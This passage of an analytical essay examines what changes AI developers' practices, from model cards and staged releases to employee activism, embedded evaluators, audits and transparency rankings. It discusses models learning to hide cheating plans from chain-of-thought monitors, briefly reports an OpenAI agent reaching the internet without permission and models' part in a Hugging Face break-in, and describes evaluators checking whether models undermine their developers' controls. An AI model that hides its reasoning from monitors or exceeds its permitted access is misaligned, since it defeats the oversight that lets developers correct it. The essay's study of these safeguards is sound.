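Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes over each. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. For one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden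 an effect in the larger batch, but the two results are weak evidence of any general effect.

If cards do bring in users, developers have a selfish reason to write them, which would help the norm spread. But the experiment measured popularity, so it does not show whether anyone avoided an unsuitable use because of a card, or whether writing about limitations led developers to fix them.

Frontier developers publish longer versions, often called system cards, which report safety tests. This practice is less settled than it appears. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, despite promising governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google said it had tested the model before release. If so, it had done at least some of the safety work without publishing the card, the reverse of what often happened with the impact statements.

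Google published its model card later, and an AI governance expert called it meagre. According to Fortune, Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. A company that can decide for itself which models the norm covers can skip a report without admitting to breaking the norm.

### The staged release of GPT-2

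In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse. OpenAI released the smallest version first and three larger ones over the next nine months, while its staff and outside partners looked for misuse.

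OpenAI changed its practice with GPT-2 by releasing the finished model in stages and using the delay to study it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it reported minimal evidence of misuse and said it hoped the AI community would develop norms for responsible publication. Critics could take this as a sign that the fear had been exaggerated, while supporters could credit the delay. The evidence can't settle the argument because OpenAI had no equivalent model, released all at once, to compare with GPT-2.

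Other researchers took an interest in the idea. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, so that outside testers would not lose access for reporting bad results. But no common practice developed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases had no standard length. It also reports that when Stability AI tried one in 2022, the company first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

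A norm of restraint breaks down more easily than a norm of sharing. If half of all authors release their code, everyone benefits from that half. But if nine developers delay a dangerous model and a tenth publishes something equivalent, the nine have held back for very little gain in safety. So each developer's willingness to wait depends heavily on what it expects the others to do.

Frontier developers still hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But each company now decides under its own safety framework, and these decisions are only loosely related to the shared publication norms that OpenAI hoped for in 2019.

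### The norm against training on written reasoning

The most promising recent case comes from inside the frontier companies and concerns the reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many current models write out before they answer or act. Developers can have software read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. But if training penalises a model for writing down such plans, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. Many safety researchers therefore think developers should not reward or punish the written reasoning during training.

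*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) made the case for preserving the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. Forty-one researchers wrote it as individuals, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. A researcher at any of these companies could now see that respected people at its competitors shared the concern. Seeing this helps end pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately share a view but assume that others don't.

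The paper recommends that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. It does not call for a ban, and Korbak and colleagues allow that a company might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning if shaping that reasoning made a model much safer.

OpenAI has a simpler rule, which is not to score a model's written reasoning during training, and has found it hard to keep. In May 2026, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that OpenAI had broken this rule while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The programs that scored the models' work had access to their reasoning. OpenAI discovered this with a new automated system that looks for such mistakes. The company found no clear damage and kept the rule.

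Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos and two other models in 8% of episodes in one stage of training. Anthropic itself had reported the problem.

The disclosures suggest that both companies have accepted the norm. Each treated a breach as a mistake worth reporting, and OpenAI built software to detect future breaches, which changes how it trains models and not just what it publishes. OpenAI had also introduced tests of how well its models' reasoning can be monitored, as the joint paper recommended.

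It is harder to say how much the paper contributed. OpenAI attributes its policy to its own earlier research, in which models learned to hide their intentions. Companies also have a practical reason to follow the rule, because readable reasoning helps them find faults in their products. The paper may have strengthened an existing agreement among safety researchers, much as the NeurIPS checklist did for code.

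Software can check the simple rule by searching the records of a training run for any program that scored the reasoning, whereas "consider the effect on monitorability" leaves far more to judgement. But a strict ban would also forbid the useful method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which trains models to write more informative reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because a model's reasoning can become misleading in other ways, for instance when training on its final answers changes how it reasons.

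However, only the companies have the training records. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its report and added information the reviewer had asked for. The reviewer broadly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions, but said the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of choosing what to reveal. Outsiders can check whether the link to a paper's code works, but they would probably learn that a developer had quietly trained on its models' reasoning only if its own staff noticed and said so.

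## The view that employees can change their companies from inside

People who count on pressure from inside point out that a frontier developer's staff usually learn of a problem before anyone outside does, and that the company would struggle to replace them. An engineer who has seen the test results can ask the company to rerun a particular test before a release, whereas an outsider can only ask it to be careful. If she resigns, she may take years of unpublished know-how to a competitor, so her manager has a reason to listen to her even if he thinks her fears are exaggerated.

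OpenAI's staff showed how strong this leverage can be after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

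But the staff were overturning a decision by the board whose job was to put OpenAI's charitable mission ahead of profit, rather than asking for more safety. Many of them also stood to gain from a share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt. Employees can use the threat of leaving to get whatever they want most, whether or not that makes the company more cautious.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard way of thinking about this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change things, by anything from a private word with a manager to a public petition. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, so voice has more time to work.

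Employees' objections are more persuasive when managers know that the employees could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first. Suppose only five members of a 20-person safety team are willing to fight rushed releases, and all five resign over the first one. Their resignations hurt the company once, but nobody left on the team will fight the next rushed release.

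Employees who leave can also start a new company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about how to develop AI safely. Anthropic has since published a great deal of safety research, and it has also given OpenAI a strong competitor to race against.

Job candidates may be able to influence a company with little effort by turning down its offer and explaining why. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. But he names no company or practice, and he has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as the employer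 that improves the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

### What practitioners say stops them

Most employees with a concern are not star researchers with offers from competitors. Interviews with more ordinary practitioners are less encouraging, and many of the obstacles they describe come from how companies organise work rather than from open hostility.

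Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, and found that checking systems for unfairness often depended on individual advocates acting on their own initiative, who risked their standing with colleagues when they slowed a project down. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 26 practitioners across 19 organisations described similar problems. They said that nobody was clearly accountable for the work, performance targets rewarded other things, and decision-makers tended to respond only to outside pressure.

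Employees whose official job is ethics also struggle to change their companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed roughly two dozen of them for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Their companies organised work around product launches and judged success by numbers, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so an ethics specialist might spend six months gaining a product manager's trust and then find that the manager had moved. Interviewees took a personal risk each time they raised an issue, and those from marginalised backgrounds felt this risk most.

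Hirschman's theory predicts that people who can't risk leaving will also find it harder to speak up, and *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) supports this. The paper draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers on five continents, whose concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had recognised an ethical problem without help but lacked the power to resolve it, and some could not risk losing an income or a work visa.

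The same studies contain some evidence about what helps. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study thought a checklist could help a lone advocate, who could point to a required step instead of seeming to impose her own opinion. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees wanted responsible AI work built into ordinary processes so that it no longer depended on volunteers. Widder and colleagues recommend that engineers build collective power.

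In a later study, *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start broad discussions of AI ethics. Power within the group and ideas about what was "in scope" affected whether people felt free to criticise. The game seemed unlikely to change products directly, but it could help people find colleagues who shared their concerns.

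All of this evidence is self-reported, mostly by people who cared enough to take part. An interviewee's account of her manager rejecting a proposal doesn't show that the proposal was right, and none of the researchers compared the products of companies that listened to their employees with those of companies that didn't. Most interviewees also had less bargaining power than a leading researcher at a frontier developer has now.

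### Project Maven and Google's promise on weapons

In March 2018, reporters revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

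On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. The company said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The employees had won their first demand, after a delay, and part of their second.

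This is some of the better evidence that employees can change a company's conduct. The employees made their demand before Google made its decision, and emails that reporters obtained showed that executives had expected the business to grow. Bad publicity also put pressure on Google, but much of it was about the employees' protest.

The principles may have affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, which would have been reason enough to withdraw.

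Other contractors continued with Maven. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in it. No contract or law bound Google to its old promise, so its managers were free to withdraw it.

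Employees had less leverage by 2024. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. That August, *Time* reported that they had received no meaningful response. Google's managers may have worried less about resignations than they had in 2018. They may also have come to see military work as more important.

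### OpenAI's exit agreements

A smaller demand succeeded much faster at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign, although he estimated the shares were most of his family's wealth.

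Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. That was a change in conduct, as former employees could now speak critically without losing money.

This demand was easier to meet than the one over Maven because changing the agreements cost OpenAI almost nothing, required no technical work, and gave competitors no advantage. The company would also have had trouble defending the old terms in public. Kokotajlo's refusal started the episode, but it might have achieved much less on its own. Vox published the documents, and two of OpenAI's best-known safety leaders had resigned the same week.

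In June 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

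By then OpenAI had already dropped the agreements that prompted the first request. It later published its internal policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised that year not to use such agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Companies were always least likely to grant the fourth request voluntarily, because it would let employees decide when to disclose company secrets. Some legislatures have since passed laws protecting whistleblowers.

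### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to force it to cooperate or to declare it a supply chain risk. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses.

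The letter was partly an attempt to reduce pluralistic ignorance. Its signers argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this strategy could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

The companies did not hold out together. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published terms allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. A few days later, after criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI added explicit language against intentional surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

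Google signed its own classified agreement in April, according to *The Information*, shortly after more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse such work. The contract reportedly allowed any lawful government purpose. It said the AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

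The employees got some of their wording into the contracts but didn't get their employers to refuse the contracts. Whether that wording restrains anyone depends on how the Pentagon interprets it, and outsiders can't see how the Pentagon uses the models. Customers were also switching from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude in protest that week, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to amend its deal even if its staff had stayed silent.

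### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest statement by AI company employees came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, though other sources give slightly different totals (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*; Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

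The signers' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. They feared that AI's abilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked only that the US government back international work on the technical and regulatory tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

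The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they asked nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that they wanted only the option of a pause, with a third party's support.

Many of the signers were people whom employees would normally petition. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive, which takes much less courage than signing the Maven letter did. Because these leaders already supported the statement, it is a poor test of whether employees can persuade reluctant managers.

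Meta's case comes closer to such a test. Its chief scientist signed the statement, but that did not commit the company to it. On the day the signature became public, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta declined to comment on the statement, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

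Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers had anticipated this by writing that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. That is a reason to want government help, but it doesn't explain why executives should wait for it before taking smaller precautions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

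### Amodei's September pledge and the evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

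Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and Amodei committed the company to it regardless of what others did. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended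 on the redacted evidence, so readers could see how much they were taking on trust, but not whether that evidence supported the conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the arrangement can restrain Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but people who don't work for Anthropic can now examine things that outsiders previously couldn't.

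OpenAI's version is narrower. The company named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' controls, and they may publicly explain the limits on their work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

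NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of the pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to go ahead voluntarily.

### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed US legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. The biggest sacrifice was a delay to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. A commenter on that post pointed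 out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

Amodei also promised an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.

| Request or promise | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US government should support tools for pacing AI (employees, July) | The White House had agreed on a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is related but doesn't pace anything |
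| Employee-like access for evaluators at Anthropic (Amodei, September) | METR had access and had published an assessment with heavy redactions |
| Employee-level access at OpenAI (Altman, September) | Four assessors had signed agreements for pilots, at least two of them short and limited in scope |
| A delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run (disclosed in November) | Under way, by Anthropic's own account |
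| A 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research (Amodei, November) | Only announced |

People disagree about how much the November steps matter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effect on AI progress rather than on Anthropic. The median estimate was that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation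 of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing the promised wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. But the value of a delay also depends on how a company uses the time. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making the model harder to steal, the risk falls even if the wait delays dangerous capabilities by only three days.

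### Whether the employees made the difference

In a July statement, more than 1,000 employees asked for a way to pace AI. Within five months, one company had delayed a model and two had let evaluators in. The statement may have influenced these decisions, but at least three other explanations would also fit the timing.

The first is the Hugging Face break-in. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: the break-in, and much faster progress since the summer as AI helped to build the next generation of AI. He links to the employees' statement and borrows its name, but doesn't list it as a reason. Altman was also talking about the break-in when he said on a podcast, the day the statement came out, that the industry might have to slow down.

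Executives also held similar views before their employees wrote the statement. In June, Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause. Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body, and Altman had endorsed the idea. The statement can't have caused these views, because its most powerful signers already held them.

Finally, both companies faced outside pressure. Nolan reports that US officials had held up or restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the two months before the statement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves",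 although the companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The accord explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. Amodei made his commitment 17 days before the signing, although he may have known that something like it was coming. OpenAI announced its pilots seven weeks after the signing and presented them as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. That pledge looks like a response to Anthropic. Commercial position may also have mattered. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

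The employees also got something different from what they had requested, which was government support for new tools. Their statement did not mention embedded evaluators, a delayed model or a 14-day wait. Their most plausible contribution, as Schulman described, was to make it common knowledge that people at rival companies shared the concern. An executive takes less risk in proposing a slowdown when the chief scientists of two competitors have publicly said that one may become necessary. That could have made the September pledges easier, but nothing in the public record shows that Amodei or Altman would otherwise have held back.

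Internal records could settle more of this than public statements can. The most useful would be:

- dated plans and budgets for embedded evaluators, showing whether the idea had approval before 28 July;
- minutes of the meetings where leaders decided on the evaluators and the training delay, with the options they rejected;
- messages in which employees asked for these particular steps, and the replies;
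- resignation letters and refused job offers that gave safety as the reason, along with any sign that leaders discussed them.

If Anthropic budgeted for METR's team in June, the statement didn't start the process. If executives rejected the idea in spring and accepted it in August, after a group of senior researchers said they would otherwise leave, the employees would have a strong claim to have changed the decision. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, so comparing their employers' decisions over the same months could help show whether signatures had any effect where the chief executive was less sympathetic.

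### Whether safety staff lend their employer credibility

Some critics think that concerned employees do more harm by staying. A respected safety team reassures recruits, customers and politicians, and the company gets that benefit whether or not it takes the team's advice. Hirschman saw something similar in President Johnson's administration during the Vietnam War, where officials who doubted the war became the administration's recognised dissenters. This eased everyone's conscience and made the dissenters' objections predictable and easy to discount.

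A modern example is the "superalignment" team that OpenAI created in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the computing power and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

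Defenders of staying reply that if every worried employee left, the company would keep building the same models with fewer people looking for faults. Some important warnings have come from inside. In May 2026, an internal team saw an OpenAI agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. Leaders failed to act in time, but without that team they would have had no warning. A company that has relied on the reputations of its safety staff also has more to lose when one of them leaves and explains why.

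That reply is more convincing when employees decide in advance what would make them leave. A researcher might tell her manager that she will resign if the company releases a model without an agreed test, or if her team receives less than half of the computing power it was promised. Without such a limit, each disappointment can seem too small to justify giving up her influence. Leike's resignation reduced some of the credibility that his team had given OpenAI, but the company had already benefited from it for ten months.

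## The view that outside scrutiny and rules change practice

OpenAI could keep refusing its superalignment team's requests because the team had no way to enforce them. A company finds it harder to ignore a law, a funder or a newspaper story that ranks its product below a competitor's. People who think outside scrutiny and rules change practice expect practitioners' conduct to follow what others measure, publish, pay for or require, whether or not practitioners agree with it.

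Financial auditing is a comparable case. Few managers would choose to pay outside accountants to check their books every year, but listed companies do it because the law requires it, and nobody judges that law by managers' attitudes to accountants. A rule also binds competitors, so a release manager who waits for a safety test no longer has to worry about losing customers to a firm that skipped it. The rule still applies after the engineers who cared most have left.

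Legislators, reporters and big customers still have to be persuaded to want the rule or the ranking, but they are far fewer than the practitioners whose work it affects.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial products that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The researchers used photographs of members of parliaments, with similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, and the least accurate misclassified about a third of them.

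They handled the result much as security researchers handle a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the companies the paper without any company names in it, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. The study, called Gender Shades, got wide press coverage.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

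| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the other two in about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

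Most evidence about what changes AI companies' practices comes from the companies' own accounts of what they changed. In this case, outsiders measured the products, used the same test both times, and could compare the results with those of other companies. Outside measurement matters because a company's own figures can be more favorable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while the outside researchers measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

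The comparison has a serious gap, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 60% that year, Amazon would have improved as much as the named companies did. The 2018 results show that the unnamed companies were behind, but they can't show whether those companies had improved. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police forces were using its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so some of the publicity had certainly reached Kairos.

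The companies also fixed the specific problem that the test measured. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 face recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. When IBM tried to diversify its data, it created a new problem by collecting photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them.

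In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Campaigners had been citing the Gender Shades audit for two years, but the announcements followed mass protests against police racism. The audit is much better evidence that naming companies can get a defect fixed within months than that it can make them give up a line of business.

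### Research money that depends on a review

Researchers wrote about harm in their NeurIPS impact statements after their experiments were over. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, when researchers apply for funding. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute explain whom their project might harm and what they will do about it. Professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy and sociology comment, and the institute doesn't release the grant until the review is complete.

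Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond further, and eventually supported all of them. The panel asked one team whether schools might use its AI tutors to replace teachers, and the team agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress at work with sensors and had promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published.

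Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the published version of the paper, *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a margin of error from 37% to 77%. "Influenced" could also mean very little, so the 16 interviews are more useful:

- Four researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One was reconsidering a whole project on sensors in buildings so that privacy became its main question.
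- Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one.
- Five said the review had changed nothing.
- One said it might have, but the data were already collected.

A quarter of the interviewees reported a definite change, which is modest but more than anyone has shown for the NeurIPS statements. These changes were self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues had no record of how the researchers had worked beforehand. A few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation also came too soon to show whether anyone kept their promises.

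Making the review compulsory seems to have mattered. According to Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, every respondent was willing to go through it again, which surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape. But among those whose proposals had passed without further questions, 37% would do it only if they had to, so a voluntary service would have lost them. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

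By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. One team planned to build software that would predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised somebody could use the software to find poisons. The panel thought the team's first precautions were too weak, and the team consulted officials and other scientists before coming back for more advice.

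A frontier developer pays for its own research, so no outside panel can hold up its funding. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before granting something else that teams compete for, such as permission to hire. Computing power could also work. However, a manager who controls the review could waive it, which a Stanford applicant can't do.

### Three editions of a transparency index

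Public rankings are meant to do for whole companies what Gender Shades did for one product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by Stanford academics, gives each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main AI model, such as the source of its training data or how the company tests for risks.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that sent in a report | Average score | Highest score |
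|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | None (researchers searched public sources) | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, along with other pressures, contributed to the rise in scores in 2024. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. But the researchers had also switched from looking for the information themselves in 2023 to asking companies to send it in 2024. Some of the new points came from companies explaining that they had not paid people to create training data. This is useful to know, but a company can disclose it without changing what it does.

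The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, while 55 were new and many of the others were stricter. Half as many companies sent reports. The researchers had to search for information on six that didn't, including Anthropic and Mistral, and may have missed some of it. The average of 41 therefore doesn't show that companies became 17 points less open.

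Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The harder test also doesn't easily explain why companies that sent reports both times lost such different numbers of points. Amazon lost two, Google six, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Meta led the index in 2023, but by 2025 it was last among the six companies that all three editions covered.

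Wan and colleagues think competition and lawsuits explain part of the secrecy. Listing training data may help copyright owners who are suing the company, and describing its computing may help a rival. Customers can push companies to disclose more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are building on. The biggest frontier developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can get the lowest scorers to improve without giving them much reason to aim for the top.

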